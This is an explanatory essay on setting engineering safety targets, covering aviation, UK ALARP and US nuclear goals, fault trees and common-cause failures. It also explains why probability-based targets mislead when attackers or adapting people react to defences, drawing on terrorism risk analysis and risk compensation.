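# Setting safety targets for strategic risks that cannot be engineered to zero

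## What is a safety target, and how do engineers set one?

A safety target is a stated limit on risk, or on a proxy for risk, that a system must meet. Regulators and designers set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and weapons. The target is often a very small number, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Designers use it to determine when they may stop adding safeguards, and regulators check the system against it.

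Engineers developed the method for harm from worn metal, corroded pipes and ageing electronics. Much other harm depends on choices that people, firms or artificial agents make in response to a system and its safeguards. This is strategic risk, for which a small risk figure can be badly misleading. Knowing where ordinary safety targets came from and what their makers assumed helps explain why.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

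A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of petrol or a live cable, while risk also includes the chance of that harm happening. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a hazard as the potential for harm in a thing's intrinsic properties, and risk as the chance that the hazard will hurt someone or something in a specified way. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that American military engineers use and usually call MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability.

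Suppose one plant kills one worker every year, while another kills nobody for a century and then a hundred people in a single accident. Each averages about one death a year, but few people would call them equally safe. HSE therefore considers both the risk to an individual and the wider concern that a hazard causes in society.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. A safety target usually sets a limit on residual risk, but it need not include a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An engineer can check a design against that rule without estimating how often anything fails.

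### Removing the hazard first

Before anyone calculates a residual risk, there is the option of not having the hazard. The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of measure by decreasing effectiveness, and engineers are to move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not achieve enough:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard altogether.
2. Change the design so that a mishap would be less severe or less likely.
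3. Add engineered features or protective devices, for instance ones that interrupt a mishap already under way.
4. Add detectors and alarms that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The order mostly reflects what has to go right for each measure to work. A relief valve has to open, an alarm needs somebody within earshot, and a procedure needs somebody who remembers it under stress. A design without the hazard needs none of this. Where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, the Department of Defense warns against using the fifth kind of measure alone. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a later change to the same standard, keeps the same scope of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from the rest.

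HSE illustrates the idea with a store of flammable material. It prefers to start from the store, though the true hazard is arguably the substance itself, because starting there leads directly to steps an operator can take. The operator can avoid keeping the substance, keep less of it, switch to a safer one or, if there is no alternative, store it better.

Chemical engineers call this way of thinking inherently safer design, and one of their standard examples is a plant that lacked it. In December 1984 some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, escaped from a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide works in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant made methyl isocyanate only as an intermediate. Workers produced it from methylamine and phosgene, then reacted it with naphthol to make the insecticide carbaryl. The tank had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber and a flare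 to protect it, but none of them prevented the disaster.

The chemistry did not require the tank. A plant can make the intermediate, methyl isocyanate, and consume it at once, leaving only a small amount in the pipework. It can also combine the same ingredients in another order, reacting naphthol with phosgene first and adding methylamine afterwards, so that methyl isocyanate never forms. The second route is hazard elimination in the strict sense, but the plant is still dangerous because it uses phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

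### One in a billion per flight hour

Flying requires height and speed, so aviation regulators had to decide how much risk to allow. Their best-known limit is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British aviation authority developed the limit in stages, beginning with the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s.

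The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems rather than from causes such as weather or pilot error. A new design should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours.

That total was awkward to use, because nobody could check it without first analysing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

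10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A failure condition here is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all pitch control. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Joint Aviation Authorities, Europe's former joint regulator, repeated the derivation in *System Design and Analysis* and conceded that the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions was assumed "arbitrarily". If a modern airliner had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times what the British authority intended.

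The limit applies to one failure condition and does not predict how often aeroplanes crash. The FAA states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because the whole method, which combines the numbers with engineering judgement, has given acceptable safety in service. That record is a reasonable basis for trusting the method, but it gives little support to the numbers on their own.

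"Per flight hour" is an average over the life of a fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur on all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has an expected count of 0.05. This fits the limit's verbal definition, a condition that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of the type. The FAA will accept a calculated figure of up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion.

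No test programme could directly confirm a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is a thousand years of flying for a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, and regulators add rules that do not depend on that calculation.

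The most important of these rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Designers must assume that any one component will fail on any one flight. For this reason, the Concorde standard at first set no number for catastrophic conditions beyond the overall total.

Hidden failures have a separate limit because an aircraft could otherwise fly for long periods one failure away from disaster while its average risk looked acceptable. In an FAA example, a backup part fails four times in a million hours, nobody notices when it fails, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that the backup has already failed is about 4 in 1,000. The main part has a 2.5 in ten million chance of failing during a two-and-a-half-hour flight, so the chance of both failing is about one in a billion. The design still does not pass, because the FAA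 limits the probability of a hidden failure of this kind to 1 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would bring it within that limit.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety regulators start from the risk to an exposed person rather than from how likely a machine is to fail. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, revised it in 1992, and later extended the approach to other industries.

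The document relies on a distinction between accepting a risk and tolerating it. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible.

This gives three regions of risk, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies to sites with major chemical hazards. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is "broadly acceptable", the operator can justify it by relying on current codes, standards and good practice. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator can show that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

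The boundaries are yearly chances of death for one person. HSE puts the upper one at 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. The lower one is 1 in a million for both. For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of death at 1 in 100 from solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend, about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home.

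Even when the risk is below the upper limit, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English courts have read "reasonably practicable" this way since a 1949 case about a miner's death, and the rule is deliberately weighted towards safety.

In a made-up example, fifty workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and a new guard would halve it to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years the guard would prevent, on average, a tenth of a death (50 × 0.0001 × 20). If the operator values a prevented death at £1 million, the benefit is £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a guard that costs £150,000. Under ALARP the operator has to fit it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £5 million, the operator could refuse. The law does not fix the point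 between these costs at which disproportion becomes gross, and reasonable people will disagree about where it is.

HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly those that involve deaths. It expects operators to follow relevant good practice whatever a risk estimate shows, so an operator cannot use a low estimate to justify leaving out a guard that everyone else in the industry has.

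### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a relative target. Its 1986 policy statement, issued seven years after the Three Mile Island accident, set two numerical objectives for people living near a nuclear plant. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

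Other kinds of accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first objective works out at about 5 in ten million a year. A target set this way changes with its baseline, so if roads become safer, the risk allowed from reactors falls even though the reactors have not changed.

Checking a reactor against the health objectives requires a long calculation that covers core damage, the containment building, the wind and the evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses a target for serious core damage, which should occur less than about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This target treats core damage as a proxy for risk. A core can melt without hurting anyone outside the site, as Three Mile Island came close to showing, but an operator can estimate the likelihood of core damage without modelling the weather.

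Set side by side, the figures do not share a unit:

| Target | Figure | Counted per | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | flight hour | the aircraft and everyone aboard |
| British upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 | person per year | a worker at the site |
| British upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 | person per year | someone exposed to the site's risk |
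| British "broadly acceptable" line | 1 in a million | person per year | worker or public |
| US nuclear, prompt death | about 5 in 10 million | person per year | an average person within a mile |
| US nuclear, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | reactor per year | the reactor |

Aviation targets are set per flight hour and the British figures per year, so one in a billion in aviation is not necessarily a thousand times stricter than a British one in a million. Suppose system failures used up the full aviation allowance of one in ten million per hour, and each failure killed everyone aboard. A passenger who flies 20 hours a year would then run a yearly risk of 2 in a million, and a pilot who flies 800 hours would run a risk of 1 in 12,500. These are upper limits, not accident rates, but they can be compared with the British figures, and the pilot's risk is well above the "broadly acceptable" line.

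It also matters who carries the risk and who benefits, which a single number for "acceptable risk" would hide. A passenger takes a risk to reach a destination, but someone who lives beside a reactor may gain no more from it than a customer two hundred miles away. HSE gives the example of a dam, which puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits. It observes that people want risks that others impose on them reduced to very low levels compared with the risks they choose.

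### Two channels and a shared fault

Engineers often draw a fault tree to find out whether a design meets a numerical target. They put the event they fear at the top and work down through everything that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. Where any one of several causes would be enough, they add the probabilities (a good approximation when the numbers are small). Where several things must fail together, they multiply the probabilities, so a system made of ordinary components can have a very low calculated probability of failure.

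Take a chemical reactor with two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the reaction. Each fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs it to act. The reactor runs away only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that strikes both, perhaps a common power supply or a technician who miscalibrates the two sensors on the same morning. The shared failures alone contribute

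0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

which is 50 in a million. The remaining failures are independent and contribute 0.00095 × 0.00095, a little under one in a million. The total is about 51 in a million. An apparently minor overlap has made the system some fifty times worse than the simple calculation promised.

The usual remedies do not help much. Adding a third channel with the same weakness cuts the independent part to less than one in a billion but leaves the shared part at 50 in a million. Making every channel ten times more reliable improves the total only tenfold, whereas it would improve the total for two fully independent channels a hundredfold. To get the total down to two in a million, the designer would have to cut the shared fraction from 5% to about 0.1%, which in practice means giving each channel its own power supply, sensors and maintenance staff.

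The result is also per demand, not per year. If the plant needs the shutdown system twice a year, 51 failures in a million demands means about one failure in 10,000 years.

In aviation, the FAA counts any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If the outcome would be catastrophic, the rule against single failures prohibits the design, however unlikely the failure is. Applicants therefore have to look for shared causes. They examine which components sit close together in each part of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre could damage at once, and where one mistake in design or maintenance could affect components that the fault tree treats as separate.

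### What "zero" can mean

People who ask for zero risk may mean different things. One meaning is that the hazard is absent. The Department of Defense reserves its lowest probability level, "Eliminated", for hazards that engineers identified and then removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot bring a hazard down to that level. The carbaryl process that never forms methyl isocyanate has zero risk of a methyl isocyanate leak in this sense, even if its operators are careless.

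More often, zero means a probability too small to worry about. The Department of Defense calls a mishap "Improbable" when its probability is below about one in a million, and treats "Eliminated" as a separate level. A catastrophic mishap that is merely improbable still counts as a medium risk, which somebody with the right authority has to accept formally. HSE notes that any risk, however remote, could still occur.

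A risk can be zero in a mathematical model but not in reality. Software engineers can prove that the program controlling a railway junction never gives a green signal to two conflicting routes, so the probability of that error is zero within the model. But the proof assumes that the track sensors detect every train, and rust on the rails can prevent them from doing so. Similarly, a fault tree calculation implicitly assigns zero probability to any path to disaster that the analyst did not think of.

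One judgement in aviation fits none of these neatly. The FAA lets an applicant disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. The part could still break in principle, but the regulator and the applicant in effect agree to leave that failure out of the model, so the model is only sound if their judgement is right.

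### What the numbers take for granted

A failure rate records how parts behaved in the past, so a target based on one assumes that the rate will stay reasonably stable. This is a fair assumption for valves and wiring, whose failure rates change with age and upkeep, but slowly enough for inspectors to notice. Where no stable frequency exists, regulators have often declined to invent one. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from its probability requirements because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. It asks for specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also does not consider numerical estimates of flight crew error feasible. The JAA took the same view of errors that remain in software after testing, and relied on controlling the development process.

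The calculations also assume that engineers know how failures depend on one another. In the shutdown example, the 5% mattered far more than the reliability of either channel, and it is usually harder to estimate. Shared failures are rare, so engineers have few to count, and the next one may come from a cause that nobody has recorded.

The last assumption is that the hazard does not react to the target. A fatigue crack grows at the same speed whatever limit the regulator publishes. People who intend harm do react, but the standards leave them out. The FAA and the JAA both exclude sabotage from the outside events that an applicant must consider. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as something that causes unintentional harm. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Anyone who uses the form of these targets for strategic risk, including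 a limit on catastrophic harm from AI, also adopts that exclusion. In the shutdown example, an intruder who knows that both channels run off one power supply can cut it on purpose. The 5% is based on a record of accidents, so it does not estimate how often that will happen.

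## Why do probability targets mislead when an attacker can react?

A plant's shared power supply has no steady failure rate if an intruder might cut it. The intruder's actions depend on their aims, what they know about the plant and which other weaknesses the owner has left. Those weaknesses change whenever the owner changes the design.

### Loss as a function of the response

In ordinary safety engineering, the expected loss from a design is a sum over possible accidents:

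R = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ,

where each p is the probability of an accident and each C is the harm it would do. A better valve lowers one of the probabilities, and a thicker wall lowers one of the harms. Shared causes aside, the other terms stay as they were, so the designer can work down the list and watch the total fall.

Strategic risk has a different form. For a design d, the loss is

L(d, a*(d)),

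where a*(d) is what other people choose once they see the design. For an attacker, a*(d) is the best response, meaning the attack that best serves the attacker's aims given d. If the owner replaces d with a new design d′, the change in loss has two parts:

- the direct effect, L(d′, a*(d)) − L(d, a*(d)), which is what the new design would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour
- the effect of the reaction, L(d′, a*(d′)) − L(d′, a*(d)).

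An estimate that holds probabilities fixed counts a safeguard's direct effect but leaves out the attacker's reaction. Suppose a firm has £100,000 of stock in one warehouse and £80,000 in another, and every year a burglar empties the fuller one. The firm installs a vault there, so that a burglary would cost it only £10,000. If the probabilities are held fixed, the estimated saving is £90,000 a year. But the burglar moves to the other warehouse and takes £80,000. His reaction adds £70,000 to the loss, so the vault saves only £20,000. The estimate of £90,000 would have been correct if the yearly loss had come from a flood in the fuller warehouse.

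The attacker's reaction can also help the defender. If the second warehouse is too far away and the burglar gives up, the vault saves the full £100,000, which is more than the firm expected. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written for the US government by a committee of outside experts, explains that analysts overstate what a defence achieves if they ignore an attacker's ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence. Since the error can go either way, a regulator cannot reliably correct for it by making the target ten times stricter.

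### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had to compare the risks to thousands of ports, stadiums and power stations. The national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, the method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Its usual form in this field is

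risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

which FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, calls a widely used approach.

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by the American research institute RAND, defines threat as the probability that somebody attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it occurs. Consequence is the expected damage if the attack does any. If a stadium faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a car bomb each year, with a 30% chance that the bomb does damage and an average of 500 deaths if it does, the risk is 0.001 × 0.3 × 500, or 0.15 expected deaths a year.

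With these definitions, the product equals the expected damage at one moment, but it can mislead when used to judge a change. Suppose the stadium's owner puts up barriers that cut vulnerability from 30% to 10%. If threat stays the same, the risk falls to 0.05 deaths a year. But attackers can see the barriers and may bomb a concert hall instead. The stadium's risk would then fall by more than the owner calculated, while the city's might hardly fall at all. RAND acknowledged that terrorists might respond to new defences in New York by choosing less protected places.

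The risk analyst Tony Cox turned this into a general objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argued that the formula fails to adjust for correlations among its terms, and that analysts cannot use the resulting scores to find the best way to divide a budget. If a storeroom has two unlocked back doors, locking only one achieves nothing because a thief will use the other, but locking both keeps the thief out. The owner cannot learn this from scores given to each door separately.

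Correlation between the timing of attacks and a site's vulnerability matters even if the defender changes nothing. Suppose the chance of a successful attack varies from day to day as guards come and go, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day when the chance is at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time, after waiting two days on average. One who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average of ten days. The site is the same in each case, so its measured vulnerability depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

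DHS's use of the formula was often cruder than these objections assume. In 2008 FEMA awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants, over half of it through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. The National Research Council found that FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. A city that strengthened its defences would therefore not have changed its vulnerability score. FEMA usually gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and the consequence figure depended mainly on population. The result was close to a population count, and the Council recommended that FEMA be open about this.

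Staff in another part of DHS showed the same committee an invented example for downtown Chicago, in which extra protection raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78. They described this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether the 31% referred to expected deaths, expected costs or something else, or whether the calculation considered threat at all.

### Estimates that an attacker can read

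A risk can also change when an attacker learns of the estimate. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker understands the ranking and chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too unlikely to succeed. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero.

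The experts cannot fix the list by moving the middle attack to the top, because the attacker will then pick whichever attack is now in the middle. Every possible ranking is wrong as long as the attacker reads the list and follows this rule.

Another attacker, with little idea which attacks would work, might instead trust the defender's experts and try whatever they rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, and a random list would be as accurate as one from the best experts in the country. The experts might produce the same list in both cases, so the defender can't tell from the list alone whether it is self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

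*Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, objects that this kind of argument assumes attackers know how the defender assigned the probabilities. The review also argues that, taken to its logical conclusion, the argument would rule out calculating any probability, leaving analysts to rely on verbal judgements, which are themselves rough probabilities that nobody has written down.

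This is a fair reply to the five-attack example, where the defender could keep the list secret. It is weaker when the defender acts on the list, because an attacker can infer a good deal from where the guards and barriers are. Brown and Cox also give two examples in which the attacker knows nothing about the defender's estimates, and these are harder to answer.

### Two targets and a better-informed attacker

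An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on different ports. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can guard one port heavily, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which would cut deaths to 200,000 at either. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds.

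In a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is twice as likely to succeed, so the defender should guard B heavily.

Now suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and find out for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With no defences, the expected number of deaths is

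0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 720,000.

If the defender guards B heavily, it is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000,

a saving of 540,000 lives. If the defender guards both ports lightly, every successful attack kills 200,000, so the figure is

(0.6 + 0.12) × 200,000 = 144,000,

a saving of 576,000. Splitting the defence is better by 36,000 expected lives, even though the defender's original probabilities were correct and the attacker never saw them.

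The advantage depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox point out that if the attacker's research could only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, B would remain the better choice whatever the attacker learned, so guarding B would be right. At the other extreme, the attacker might learn for certain whether each attack would work. If both would, the attacker is assumed to choose A.

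So far the attacker has ignored the defences, because guards in this example reduce the number of deaths without making an attack less likely to succeed. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would take notice of them. With B heavily guarded, attacking B would kill 60,000 people on average and attacking A 300,000, so this attacker switches to A. The expected deaths for each kind of attacker are:

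| Attacker | Guard B heavily | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Wants success, cannot investigate | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Wants success, can investigate B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Wants success, can investigate both | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Wants the most deaths, cannot investigate | 300,000 | 120,000 |

If a regulator set a limit of 100,000 expected deaths and tested each design against the attacker in the top row, guarding B would pass and splitting the defence would fail. But against every other attacker in the table, guarding B exceeds the limit and is worse than splitting the defence.

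When a defender does not know which attacker to expect, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the design with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the cases the defender cannot rule out. Here that means splitting the defence, which gives a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths rather than 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to be the simple one in the top row, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B.

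They conclude from this example that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both targets, since the attacker then sometimes learns that neither would work and doesn't attack. The chance of an attack does fall, from certainty to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. With no defences, expected deaths therefore rise to 720,000, from 600,000 when the attacker has to guess. A safety target for the number of attacks and one for the number of deaths would rank these two situations in opposite orders.

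*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares, more generally, how a defender should divide a budget against "probabilistic" risk, which comes from chance, and "strategic" risk, which comes from an adversary. Its model assumes that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. If the risk is probabilistic, the defender does best to concentrate money on the sites where it achieves most, but a defender facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

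Suppose a storm would do 100 units of damage at one site and 90 at another, and has an 80% chance of hitting the first and a 20% chance of hitting the second. The owner has enough money to remove 50 units in total. Spending everything on the first site leaves 50 and 90, for an expected loss of 58. Spending 30 on the first and 20 on the second leaves 70 at both, for an expected loss of 70, so concentrating the money is better against the storm. But an adversary who always strikes where the damage is greatest would do 90 units of damage to the concentrated defence and 70 to the even one. An engineer who isn't told which kind of risk it is may therefore calculate correctly and still recommend the wrong defence.

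### Past attacks as a guide

Analysts might try to avoid guesswork by using a long record of real attacks. In another invented case, Brown and Cox give the defender a record of more than two thousand attacks, in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%. The defender can improve protection against one type, and A seems the obvious choice.

The attackers know something that the defender does not. Some of them are well trained and some are not, and the two groups have favoured different attacks:

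| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed, for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks easier in the combined record only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, while ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the B attacks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

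Suppose the defender strengthens protection against A so much that every attacker switches to B. If the same 1,011 elite and 1,100 ordinary attacks took place at B's success rates, about 919 of the elite attacks and 110 of the ordinary ones would succeed. The defender's spending would have raised the number of successful attacks by two thirds, from 615 to roughly 1,029.

The size of that jump depends heavily on eleven elite attacks, and a real analyst would want more evidence before trusting a 91% success rate. But more data of the kind the defender already has would not help predict the result of a new defence. A record ten times as long with the same mix of attackers would give the same 46% and 11%, with narrower error bars. The defender needs to know which attackers would switch and how well they would do, which the overall success rates do not show.

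### The case for keeping the probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also assumed that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

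There is a good case for using probabilities even when an attacker can react. A probability in this sense describes the analyst's own uncertainty, so an analyst can have one about another person's decision. Insurers have to price terrorism cover and governments have to divide budgets whether or not they state a probability. In the two-port case, a defender who knows that the attacker can investigate B gives B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4. These are ordinary probabilities, conditional on what the defender knows, and Brown and Cox use them to calculate their figure of 576,000. The conventional analysis went wrong because it left out a step in the attacker's decision, and a defender who includes that step can still use probabilities.

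Ezell also argued, in a letter with a co-author, that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. The defender in the historical example does not know about the elite group and so will protect the wrong target, however carefully they consider the attackers' point of view.

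Another complaint in the letter was that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and the formula does not always rank defences correctly. But invented cases cannot show how often it misleads people in practice.

Evidence about real forecasts is scarcer, and none that Brown and Cox cite tests the formula directly. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) for the claim that experts' probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. In their reply, they also quote an evaluation of a Pentagon system for predicting crises. The system's developers found that a simple model based mostly on what had happened in the previous period could come close to their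 targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Such a model does well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every new conflict. A defender who relied on a model like this would also miss a new kind of attack.

The National Research Council took a position between the two camps. It found threat, vulnerability and consequence "philosophically suitable" as a way of breaking risk into parts, and judged DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. But it concluded that multiplying the three terms was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. The committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities that capture how the terms depend on one another, and then multiply those. But it thought they could not so simply represent feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one term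 then changes the others.

The Council also cited a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer who had led the best-known American study of reactor accident risk. He wrote that the study was based on the assumption that failures are basically random, which was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts.

### Calculating the attacker's choice

None of these critics thinks strategic risk is beyond calculation. Brown and Cox write that analysts can model what an attacker may learn and do, for instance with decision trees or game trees, and that leaving this out is the mistake. Cox recommends a two-level calculation. For each affordable design d, the defender works out the attacker's best response, a*(d), and records the resulting loss, L(d, a*(d)). The defender then picks the design with the smallest loss. In the warehouse example, the firm records a loss of £80,000 for the vault and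 can compare it with the loss for, say, better locks on both buildings.

The defender now has to estimate the attacker's aims, options and information instead of the probability of an attack, and these are also difficult to estimate. In the table for the two ports, changing only the attacker's aim raised the expected deaths with B guarded from 60,000 to 300,000. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that many game-theoretic models assume complete information and full rationality, and it quotes Ezell and colleagues' worry that the insight from such a model might be for "the wrong game". If the defender must also allow for an attacker who anticipates the defence, the calculation becomes a search for an equilibrium.

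In 2010 the National Research Council reported that specialists were divided. Some thought traditional methods were acceptable if the attack scenario was narrow enough, while others wanted to replace them with game theory, which nobody had yet developed for problems of realistic complexity. The Council recommended that DHS explore alternatives to fixed probabilities for an intelligent adversary's decisions. It also suggested that analysts finish a risk analysis, ask how terrorists would respond to the defences it recommends, and run it again with that response included, which requires no new theory.

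RAND regarded threat as probably the greatest source of uncertainty, but thought that engineers could often make reasonably good estimates of vulnerability to an attack of a given type and size. Whether a wall survives a particular explosion depends on the wall and the explosive, and engineers can assess this with much the same methods they use for wind or earthquakes. A regulator can therefore require that a building remain standing after a bomb of a stated size goes off at a stated distance, and an engineer can check the design without knowing how likely such an attack is. But the requirement does not limit the owner's total risk, because an attacker who learns of it can use a larger bomb or attack the building next door.

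## How does risk shift when people and markets adapt without meaning harm?

Risk can shift when nobody wants harm, in much the same way as when a burglar finds a vault in one warehouse and robs the other. A driver with better brakes may leave less room behind the car in front. A bank that obeys its risk limit may sell shares in a falling market and push the price down further. Both are responding sensibly to a safeguard, but the risk is still strategic because the harm depends on how they respond.

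### Better brakes, closer following

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the evidence.

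Suppose a device halves a driver's risk of death if driving stays the same, and drivers respond in ways that raise the risk by 40%. The new risk is

0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7

of the old one, so the device cuts risk by 30% instead of 50%. The drivers are still safer than before, and they would have to double the danger of their driving to cancel the benefit. A weaker device is easier to cancel. If it cuts risk by only 10%, driving that is 11% more dangerous is enough.

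Pedestrians face the extra danger from riskier driving but get no protection from the device. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) puts American road deaths in the 1980s and 1990s at roughly 35,000 a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them. If driving didn't change, the device would halve deaths inside cars and cut the total from 40,000 to 22,500. If riskier driving raises the danger by 40% for everybody on the road, 24,500 people die inside cars and 7,000 outside, a total of 31,500. That is still a large improvement on 40,000, but 2,000 more people die outside cars.

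Researchers can test whether a seat-belt law changes how people drive by looking at cyclists' deaths. A seat belt cannot directly protect or injure a cyclist, so if these deaths rise after the law, changed driving is a possible cause.

### Did safer cars save lives?

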